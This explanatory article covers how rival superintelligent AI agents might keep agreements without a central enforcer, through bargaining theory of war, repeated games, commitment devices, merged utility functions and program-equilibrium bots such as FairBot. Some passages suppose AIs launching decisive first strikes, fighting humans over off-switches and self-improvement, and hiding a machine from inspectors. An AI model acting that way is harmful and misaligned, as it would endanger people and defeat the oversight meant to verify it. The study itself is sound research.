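# Merged Utility Functions and Mutually Verified Agreements as Substitutes for Central Enforcement

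## What would merged values and verified agreements replace?

Merged utility functions and mutually verified agreements are proposals for keeping the peace among very capable agents that have different goals and no higher authority over them. The proposals draw on game theory, decision theory and the study of artificial intelligence. These agents are usually superintelligent AI systems, which are far better than any human at most things, including planning, engineering and persuasion. Such an agent could perhaps let a rival inspect its code, or join the rival in building a new machine to act for both. People and governments can do neither, and they have mostly relied on a guardian to enforce the peace.

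A guardian is a central enforcer, human or artificial, strong enough to make every party keep an agreement. Police and courts enforce agreements inside a well-run state. Nobody does so between states, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. A world government could be a guardian, and so could a single AI system with a mandate to stop anyone from attacking anyone else. The worry is that a body strong enough to enforce any agreement is also strong enough to rewrite it, which is a reason to ask whether the parties could keep their agreements without one.

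### Groups that still disagree

Suppose several groups of people, each united by a shared set of values, each hold a share of the world's resources. Each group has its own superintelligent agent to represent it. The groups have had time to think, with excellent advice, and their values still differ.

That last assumption needs some defence, since many people expect disagreement to shrink as knowledge grows. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that it will. Much of today's moral agreement concerns goods like health and wealth, which serve almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of those, people turn to what they value for its own sake, and they disagree about that. A life designed for the most intense pleasure and a life designed to satisfy preferences both start with good health,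 but they end up looking very different. Superintelligent advisers would correct factual and logical mistakes, but they would not obviously bring together people who start from different moral premises and trust different ways of reflecting. Forethought therefore sees trade and compromise as a likelier route to a very good future than general agreement. This is argument rather than evidence, but lasting disagreement is the right case to plan for, because groups that came to agree about everything would have much less to fight over.

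How the agents keep the peace also matters to bystanders. The economist Robin Hanson once compared humans in an age of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country, who need the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect their property. If the robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, human property might be safe for a long time. Wei Dai (2019) replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws among themselves. Dai thought this ability likely but did not try to prove it. If Dai is right, humans could not count on the AIs' own legal system to protect their property, because the AIs would not need one.

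### Why war is a puzzle

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The sizes of the numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability, so a fair coin toss between an outcome rated 10 and one rated 0 has an expected utility of 5. An agent that maximises expected utility would choose a guaranteed outcome rated 6 over that toss, but would choose the toss over a guaranteed outcome rated 4. Whether advanced AI systems will contain a utility function is an open question, and commenters under Dai's post disagreed about it. For the argument about war, it is enough that the agent chooses as if it had one.

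A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and no party worse off. Parties can agree on such a change even if they despise each other's values.

Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 from the fighting whoever wins. The expected value of fighting is then 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 for A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 for B, a total of 80. If they agree to split the prize instead, they have the full 100 to share, so any split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 is better for both than fighting.

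The political scientist James Fearon built a theory on this gap in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is p, and the two sides' costs of fighting are a and b, then the bargaining range, the set of shares for A that both sides prefer to war, runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is the total cost of fighting, so it exists whenever war costs anything. The result assumes that the two sides do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize finely.

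Given this arithmetic, several familiar explanations of war fail. One is that states fight when they expect to gain by it. Suppose A currently holds only 20 of the prize. A would rather fight than keep 20, but it would also rather accept 55 than fight, and B would rather concede 55 than be attacked. Another explanation is that wars happen because, under anarchy, nothing prevents them. Fearon found this incomplete, since nothing prevents the bargain either. The absence of a guardian does not by itself explain a war. One also has to say which bargain that absence makes unattainable and how.

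Fearon was describing an ideal case, a rational state that acts as a single agent. He did not deny that leaders misjudge, or that those who order a war often leave others to suffer the harm. Superintelligent agents might fit this ideal better than the governments that went to war in 1914 did, although nothing guarantees it.

### Why the bargain can fail

Fearon's first explanation is private information combined with a reason to bluff. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.5. A holds out for 70 and B for 40, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Two rational agents with the same evidence should not disagree like this, so at least one must know something the other does not. A cannot easily settle the disagreement by telling B it is strong, because a weak A would also gain from saying so, and B therefore learns little from the claim.

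Proof may be no easier. Just before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. Announcing these advantages would not have convinced Russian leaders, and Japan could not have explained its war plan without ruining it.

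The second explanation is the inability to commit. To commit is to bind one's own future action in a way that others can see and rely on. Without commitment, both sides may agree on every fact and still fight. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers mutual peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise peace. Repeated meetings do not help, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and cannot retaliate.

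Suppose A has a 0.75 probability of winning if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does. A surprise attack is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. A needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 45, but they have only 100 to divide. Both would prefer a split of 60 to 40 to a war in which they attacked at once, but A would break it. Fearon doubted that this temptation often causes war by itself, since Europe's powers had been at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thought it more often narrows the range of safe bargains and makes every other problem worse.

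A shift in power over time can do the same damage without any surprise. Suppose that a prize of 100 arrives every year for five years, and that whoever wins a war takes all the prizes still to come. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and 0.9 from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 190 to B. If B waits, A could get 0.9 × 400 − 10 = 350 by fighting next year for the remaining 400, so B cannot believe any promise that leaves it more than 50 of them. Even if A also hands over all of this year's prize, the most it can give today, B gets only 150, so B attacks. A deal that gave B 200 and A 300 over the five years would have been better for both than war, which is worth only 290 to A. B fights because it expects to have to accept worse terms later, even if it has no fear of being attacked.

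In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives the general condition that bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one round and the next by more than peace would save. In the five-year case, the value of war to A rises by 60, from 290 to 350, but peace saves only 20.

Fearon's remaining explanation for war is that the parties cannot divide the prize. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which could not be shared. Fearon found this the least convincing of his explanations, because parties can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argued that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. If A and B cannot split their 100, they can still hold a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6. The lottery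 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war with the same odds is worth 50 and 30. The lottery fails only if the loser can refuse the result and fight anyway. Powell compares it to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a trial provided that the loser cannot then go to court.

### Knowing who would win is not enough

The same lottery came up in the discussion under Dai's post. One commenter suggested that war happens only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win, so AIs would fight less than humans if they were better at establishing that knowledge. A reply gave a counterexample in which everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each side. With enforceable agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting and save the money. Without them, A would attack anyway if it lost the roll. This would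 raise B's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99, so B has no reason to roll.

Under the second arrangement in the reply, B could submit for certain, and A could compensate B for the one-in-ten chance it gave up. But once A is in control, it can seize everything B owns, including the compensation. Tribute has the same problem. If B pays A not to attack, A can take the payment and attack later, perhaps with weapons the payment bought. Fearon's historical parallel is Finland in 1939, which refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

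Better information can even bring a war closer. Powell gives the example of Britain in the same year, when the government became more convinced that it would rather fight than concede what Hitler wanted as it grew more certain of his aims. Two agents that could read each other perfectly couldn't bluff each other, but they might still be in the gunslingers' position.

How much of this applies to advanced AI depends on the parties. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human power, and expects both kinds of failure to be common. People find AI capabilities hard to measure, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Capabilities can also jump, which gives the side in relative decline a reason to strike early. Some of the most likely disputes are over sources of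 power, such as an AI's freedom to improve itself or human control of an off-switch, so any compromise changes who would win the next dispute. Two superintelligent rivals might measure each other more accurately than humans can measure either. But sudden shifts in power look just as dangerous between them, and possibly more so, if both are improving quickly and at different rates.

### Choosing a bargain and making it stick

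The parties in these cases face two separate problems. They must choose one bargain out of many, and then ensure that everyone keeps to it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states meets both problems in that order, whether over arms, trade or the environment.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of the enforcement problem. Two players, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate (keep the agreement) or defect (break it). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

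| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, A gets one more point by defecting, and the same is true for B. Two rational players who care only about these payoffs will therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A prior promise to cooperate doesn't change this, because each player still gets more by breaking it.

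A guardian changes the payoffs by taking, say, 2 points from anyone who defects. Betraying a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector yields −1, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Both players cooperate, and the guardian never has to collect the fine as long as they believe it would.

The table has only one outcome in which both cooperate, so it leaves out the problem of choosing among several. In the dispute over 100, any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is a cooperative outcome. A would like 69 and B would like A to have 51, and each can hold out, hoping the other gives in first. A guardian may also choose the split, as a judge does when setting damages, but that is a different job from punishing cheats.

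Making agreements easier to enforce can make them harder to reach. In Fearon's model, the parties first bargain over terms and then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The more they care about the future, the easier the agreement is to enforce, because cheating would lose them future cooperation. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms in a lasting deal, so they bargain harder and may delay agreement. If the same holds for AI agents, perfect enforcement would give each side the strongest reason to fight over terms, because the agreement would bind them forever.

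Commenters under Dai's post disagreed about whether humans suffer more from failing to agree on terms or from being unable to enforce agreements. One pointed to children fighting over a toy and couples arguing about the dishes as failures to agree on terms. Another pointed to large companies, where everyone might gladly agree to stop shirking and empire-building if anyone could enforce it. The proposals for doing without a central enforcer mostly take the second view and try to solve the enforcement problem.

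In a program game, each agent submits a program that can read the other programs before acting, so its cooperation can depend on what the others will do. A self-enforcing agreement doesn't require inspecting code, because each party would be worse off if it broke the agreement. The most drastic proposal is a joint successor, a new agent that the rivals design together and give their resources to. Writers on AI were already asking in 2008 whether such rivals would trade or merge. The successor would pursue a merged utility function, usually a weighted sum of the rivals' own. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and B, which would get 30 from war and hopes for 49 from peace, will want different weights from A.

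## Can an agreement hold on the parties' own interests alone?

The simplest substitute for a central enforcer is a self-enforcing agreement. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives the basic condition that a party breaks off only if its immediate gain from doing so exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing, with later gains counting for less. Nobody outside the agreement judges violations or sets damages. Telser (1987) noted that a party that discovers a breach can only respond by ending the agreement. Firms that secretly fix prices are in this position, since no court will enforce a cartel.

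### How repetition replaces the fine

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section every period, with no known end. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

Whether this works depends on the players' discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one point next period. With δ = 0.9, a point two periods from now is worth 0.81 today. The discount factor can also stand for the probability that the relationship continues for another period, so even a patient agent has a low δ if it expects to be shut down soon.

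If A cheats, it gains 1 point immediately (3 instead of 2) but loses 1 point in every later period (1 instead of 2). The present value of that loss is δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). A therefore keeps the agreement if δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. A cheats at δ = 0.4, where the future loss is worth only 0.67, but keeps the agreement at δ = 0.9, where the loss is worth 9.

The threat is believable because once A is defecting forever, B does best by defecting too. The two strategies form an equilibrium, so neither player can gain by switching alone, and this remains true after a breach. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same threshold. Below 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect every period.

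The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, applies to any repeated game in which the players are patient enough. Any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium in such a game, provided that each player gets more than the others could force it down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, since a player who always defects gets at least 1. Equal cooperation is therefore only one possibility. A could also defect against a cooperating B in four periods out of ten, with both cooperating in the other six. A would average 2.4 and B only 1.2, but B would still accept this if the alternative was 1 forever. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Repetition can therefore sustain an agreement, but it doesn't determine which one A and B choose.

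Harsher punishments can sustain more agreements, but they may hurt the punisher too. Fudenberg and Maskin note that punishers must therefore face punishment themselves if they let a cheat off. For two players, they solved this by having both sides inflict the worst they can on each other for a fixed number of periods and then return to cooperation. With more players, those who carry out a punishment may need a reward afterwards, and the proof requires a game in which they can be rewarded separately.

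Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma breaks down if the players know which period is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that period, so both players defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Cooperation can return in a long but finite game if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is irrational, for example that it would punish cheating however much this harmed itself. This would not help two agents that understood each other completely, because it depends on each being unsure about the other.

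### Breaches that go unnoticed

So far B has seen every breach. Now suppose B detects each breach only with probability q, and otherwise carries on as if nothing had happened. A still gains 1 by cheating, but the expected loss shrinks to q × δ/(1 − δ). The loss is at least as large as the gain when δ is at least 1/(1 + q).

With certain detection, the threshold discount factor is 1/2, as before. It rises to 0.67 when q = 0.5, about 0.91 when q = 0.1, and about 0.99 when q = 0.01. Patience can thus compensate for quite poor monitoring. An agent that expects to exist for millions of years might well have a discount factor above 0.91, although intelligence doesn't guarantee it.

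The calculation assumes that B can't work out from its own payoff that A has cheated. This assumption fits a secret weapons programme, which does B no harm until A uses the weapons, but not a seizure of B's territory. The calculation also assumes that B never sees a breach that did not happen. With permanent punishment, one false alarm ends cooperation for good, and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each period would end it after 100 periods on average. A shorter punishment would let cooperation resume, but it would deter cheating less. If A and B return to cooperation after two periods of mutual defection, the threshold with perfect detection rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. With only one period of punishment, no player that discounts the future at all would keep the agreement.

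### Attacks that leave nobody to retaliate

All these punishments require a victim who is still able to carry them out. Suppose A can launch a surprise attack that succeeds with probability w. A gets 3 per period forever if the attack succeeds, and 1 per period forever if it fails and leaves the two sides stuck in hostility. The attack is worth 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w per period on average, and cooperation is worth 2, so A does better by attacking once w exceeds 1/2.

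The discount factor cancels out because A is comparing two streams that both last forever, and caring more about the future raises the value of both in the same proportion. A more severe penalty for failure helps somewhat to deter an attack. If a failed attack leaves A with 0 forever, w has to exceed 2/3 for attacking to be worthwhile. But no penalty for failure deters an attack that is certain to succeed.

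Patience can even make an attack more likely. Let w be 0.6, and suppose A loses 4 points once, at the start, if it attacks. With δ = 0.9, the attack is worth 22 − 4 = 18 and peace is worth 20, so A keeps the peace. With δ = 0.98, the attack is worth 110 − 4 = 106 and peace is worth 100, so A attacks. The more patient agent gives more weight to the later gains from victory, while the initial loss is still only 4.

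Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argued that rivals who are not mistaken about anything may go to war because an advantage won today can compound. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, tested the idea on 72 students. Each round, pairs of students had 100 points to divide, and each student could choose to split them or flip a coin. If both chose to split, each got 50 points minus a fee of 30 that represented the cost of staying armed. If either chose the coin, the winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later round, while the loser lost 30 in the first round and got nothing after that.

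When there was no chance of a second round, splitting was worth 20 points to each player and the coin toss was worth 5 on average. When each round had a 75 per cent chance of leading to another, splitting was worth 80 and the coin toss 155. The students chose the coin toss 27 per cent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 63 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent, and 66 per cent when it was 75 per cent. Both players chose to split in about half of the one-round matches, but in only 8 per cent of the matches with a 75 per cent chance of another round.

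The experimenters chose payoffs that made fighting worthwhile, so the result shows how people respond to such a situation but is little evidence of how common it is. On that question, McBride and Skaperdas cite civil wars, which last more than seven years on average even though that should be long enough for each side to learn how strong the other is. This is suggestive, but long wars could have other causes.

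In the experiment, much of the attraction of fighting came from the fee for armed peace, which the winner could stop paying. If the two players could have bound themselves to disarm, each would have received 50 points a round. With the longest expected future, that would have been worth 200 points, more than the 155 expected from the coin toss that decided a fight. McBride and Skaperdas doubt that trust alone will often secure such an agreement, and suggest that rivals may need courts or other third parties to enforce long-term agreements.

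### Other ways to make a promise believable

A commitment device is anything that compels a party to do what it promised. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft devices, which change a party's incentives as a fine does, from hard ones, which remove options, as an invader does by burning its own boats. With either kind, the commitment must be conditional to secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If B binds itself to cooperate whatever happens, A defects and gets 3. If B binds itself to cooperate if and only if A does, A gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

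*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, surveys the commitment devices that advanced AI systems might use when no single system dominates. The table lists these devices, along with a much older one, hostages.

| Device | Why others might believe the promise | Need for a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Cheating would cost the agent future deals | No enforcer, but future partners must learn of the breach |
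| Hostages | The other side holds something the agent would hate to lose | None, unless someone neutral holds it |
| Delegation | The agent appoints a representative whose own goals favour keeping the promise | None, if others can see that the appointment is irreversible |
| Self-modification | The agent rebuilds itself so that others can read its intentions | Optional: a rival or a trusted inspector can do the reading |
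| Automatic devices | A simple mechanism carries out the promise by itself | None |
| Values | The agent cares about keeping its word | None, but others need evidence of where the values came from |
| Trust networks | An intermediary whom both sides trust vouches for each | Yes, at least one other agent |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system judges whether the promise is sincere | Yes |

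Reputation extends the repeated game, because a party that cheats one partner can lose future deals with others. It needs accurate monitoring and patient players, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes. It also works best in a large market, and a handful of superintelligent rivals would be a very small one. The economists Milgrom, North and Weingast asked why, if reputation can secure honest trade, people have so often built formal institutions as well, such as the notaries who recorded agreements in medieval Italian cities. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that honesty over small matters is weak evidence of honesty over large ones. Almost any agent would behave well while the stakes were low. The stakes are highest when one agent could wipe out the others, since it would then have no future partners to worry about.

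One commenter replied that if people stopped trusting small acts of honesty, fewer agents would bother to fake them, and those acts would become better evidence again. The commenter also suggested that rivals could use their early dealings to arrange for many small decisions instead of a few huge ones. The second suggestion seems stronger to the extent that the rivals can carry it out, because no single decision would then be decisive, but it does not help once one side has the means to strike.

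Hostages work even when the parties have no long future together. If A and B each give the other something worth 2 points to its owner, and the holder destroys it if the owner breaches, the effect is the same as the guardian's fine of 2. The holder may be tempted to keep the hostage even if there is no breach, so the best hostage is one that only its owner values. Alternatively, a neutral party can hold it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists legal contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until both sides have performed, among the devices that could serve AI agents. But both devices usually rely on courts, which are a form of guardian.

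A business owner can delegate to a manager whose job is to keep the firm in its market, whatever that does to profits. Such a manager will fight a newcomer that a profit-seeking owner might tolerate, and a newcomer who knows this may stay away. This works only if the owner cannot replace the manager when the fight becomes expensive. If the delegate is as complex as the agent that appointed it, rivals may also find it just as hard to understand.

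Self-modification leaves a similar gap in verification. An agent could make its own mind fully open to inspection after setting up something harmful elsewhere, such as a hidden machine with other instructions, and inspecting the agent would not reveal it.

Automatic devices avoid the problem by being simple. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor readings, with very little human involvement. Such a device can make retaliation credible, but it cannot follow the terms of a complicated treaty. Faulty readings have also brought nuclear powers close to launching by mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that strong commitments can remove any chance of correcting an error when the stakes are high, and can make extortion easier.

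The last two devices openly bring in other agents. In a trust network, A might trust B because they share components, and B might trust C because they have a long history, so A and C could deal through B. This fails if B has a reason to lie. A central arbitrator would have far more computing power than any party and, in the mildest version, would only judge sincerity, not punish. Rivals could build it together so that none could secretly bias it. They would also have to keep giving it enough resources to stay ahead of them as they grew.

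Nobody knows how much more intelligent than the parties an arbitrator would have to be to understand them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that humans, with about 86 billion neurons each, still largely fail to understand a worm with 302. A commenter objected that researchers have the worm's wiring diagram but not the strengths of its connections, so the failure may reflect missing data more than a lack of intelligence. Another asked whether such an arbitrator would be a singleton, meaning a single top-level decision-maker that no rival can overrule. An arbitrator that only gives opinions would not be one, but every agreement would still depend on its honesty, and *Conditional Recall* notes that mediators may act in their own interest.

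Hidden breaches and decisive first strikes remain the hard cases, and they need different remedies. Modest monitoring is enough to deter a patient agent from ordinary cheating. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the probability of detection only has to be just over 5 per cent. Even certain detection does not help against a strike that would end the game if it comes after the strike. The intended victim has to learn of the attack in time to stop it, or the attacker has to be unable to launch it. Reading a rival's source code might give that warning.

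## How can agents that read each other's code keep a bargain?

If B's machines can read A's program and check what it will do, they can respond in the same round, before A gains anything.

Game theorists model agents that read each other's code with the program game. It starts from an ordinary game, such as the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs an action, and the players get the original game's payoffs for those two actions. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz (2004) named the concept in *Program Equilibrium*.

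The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, since nothing A submits can change B's action, and the best reply to a defector is to defect. Mutual defection, with 1 point each, therefore remains possible, but code reading also allows better equilibria.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The oldest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, and J. V. Howard, Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each presented it again over the next twenty years. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

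If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so this is a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and no third party punishes defection.

The same device would help in the earlier example of a surprise attack. A and B both preferred a 60–40 split to open war, but A could get 65 by striking first. Suppose each side puts its weapons under the control of a program that holds fire only if the other side's program is a copy. If A submits a program that attacks, B's program attacks at the same moment, so A gets 50, its payoff from open war, and would have done better to keep its 60. B can therefore deter a first strike even if it could not survive one, as long as its program can read A's in time.

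CliqueBot is fragile because it compares programs' text rather than their behaviour. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of two CliqueBots that defect against each other because their comments differ, even though comments are notes to human readers and have no effect on what a program does. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages also defect against each other. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space would be enough to make them defect. One could give each program a list of other texts to accept, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

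How much this matters depends on whether the players can talk first. Oesterheld noted that they can sometimes agree on a program's text and both submit it. Two superintelligent rivals negotiating a treaty could presumably do that, and CliqueBot might then be all they need. CliqueBot is much less suited to agents built separately by different groups, especially if their programs do more than play one game.

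An obvious improvement is to make a program's action depend on what the other program does. A could submit a program that runs B's program and copies its action. This works if A submits first and B then replies, since B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But if both players submit such a program, A's runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end.

### Proving that the other side will cooperate

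Barasz and colleagues published a program called FairBot, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. FairBot reasons about the other program instead of running it. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and it cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can describe programs because a program's text can be coded as a number.

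FairBot easily finds a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates too. It defects against DefectBot because "DefectBot cooperates" is false and therefore can't be proved, as long as the axioms prove only true statements. For the same reason, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This result is counterintuitive, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, and neither is instructed to go first, so it seems that both searches should fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them gave the wrong answer at first, as Critch had.

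The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof". Löb's theorem holds for any formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

In words, if a system can prove that P would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove P itself. Even a sound system therefore cannot prove □P → P for every P, although this formula only means that a proof of P would guarantee its truth. For example, let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that 0 = 1 has no proof, which is equivalent to the system being consistent. If the system could prove that, Löb's theorem would give it a proof of 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

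Let a be the statement "A's FairBot cooperates" and b the statement "B's FairBot cooperates". Barasz and colleagues argue as follows.

1. If b has a proof, A's FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □b → a. In the same way, □a → b.
2. Anyone with a proof of "a and b" can extract a proof of each half. By step 1, both programs then cooperate, so □(a and b) → (a and b).
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the text of the programs, so Peano Arithmetic can prove them. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove "a and b".
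4. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

A proof of cooperation can get started through a sentence that refers to itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains that the proof of Löb's theorem uses such a sentence, here called S: "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose S has a proof. Then the system can prove both S and the fact that S has a proof, so it can prove that both programs cooperate. The programs would find that proof and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what S states. This argument is itself a proof of S, so the programs do cooperate, without an endless chain in which A waits for B and B waits for A.

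Two FairBots can cooperate even if their source code differs. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs from somewhat different axioms, provided the axioms have enough in common.

Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot's main fault to be that it cooperates with CooperateBot, getting 2 when it could defect and get 3. They designed PrudentBot to get the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and that it defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot doesn't defect against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot meet both conditions, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

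The second test needs stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses PA+1 for this test, which adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom.

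PrudentBot does better for its owner than FairBot does, and Critch and colleagues suggest that it might drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would leave DefectBots with fewer victims. But a party that cannot make its cooperation conditional is in the position of CooperateBot, and it would be safer facing FairBot.

### Agents with limited computing power

FairBot as described can't be implemented, because no procedure can always determine whether a statement has a proof, and a search with no limit may never end. Critch's version checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. If k is very small, no such proof fits within the limit, so two copies defect against each other.

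For large k, the outcome depends on whether Löb's theorem still holds when proof length is limited, and Critch proved that a version of it does. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with search limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. Then p(k) holds for every k above some threshold, and the system can prove this too. So two bounded FairBots cooperate once their limits are large enough. The two limits can differ, and the result extends to any two programs that each cooperate whenever there is a reasonably short proof that the other will, with some extra allowance for the length of the other program's text.

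Searching every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the search order. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This answer works well for short programs with clear code, but less well for large neural networks. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of such a system.

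### Simulation that comes to an end

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to the idea of running the other program and gives a simple way to stop the endless loop. Its program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program with its own code as the input and copies the resulting action. It resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

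Let ε be 0.05 and suppose both players submit this program. A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and so on, but each program in the chain has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating outright instead. The chain is 20 programs long on average and ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that action, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

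If B submits DefectBot instead, A's program cooperates 5 per cent of the time and otherwise defects. B gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, B gains nothing by cheating as long as ε is no more than 1/2. However, A's program is slightly exploitable, since it averages 0.95 against DefectBot, where FairBot would get 1.

An agent can simulate another program without understanding it. But with three or more players, the number of simulations can grow without limit. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both of the others 95 per cent of the time starts 1.9 new simulations on average, and each of those may start two more. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same stream of random numbers, which determines how many further rounds of simulation each copy runs, so that all the simulations stop together.

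These approaches were meant to be robust, so a fair test is whether they work with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot and the grounded program cooperate. The grounded program either cooperates or copies FairBot's action, so it cooperates if FairBot does. If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and therefore the grounded program does too. This statement has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the grounded program provably cooperates, and FairBot finds the proof.

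A slightly modified PrudentBot, whose second test tolerates an opponent that occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, also cooperates with the grounded program. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the others. These results are encouraging for groups that design their agents separately, although Oesterheld's proofs mostly set aside limits on proof length. "Robust" also has no agreed definition here. Oesterheld told Filan that it is still an intuitive notion, and that a game theorist who saw the work at a conference found this strange.

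### Designs that look cooperative and are not

Critch and colleagues compared the bounded FairBot with its mirror image, which they call CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD searches for a proof that the other program will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. It never defects against a program that cooperates with it, so it seems more cooperative than FairBot.

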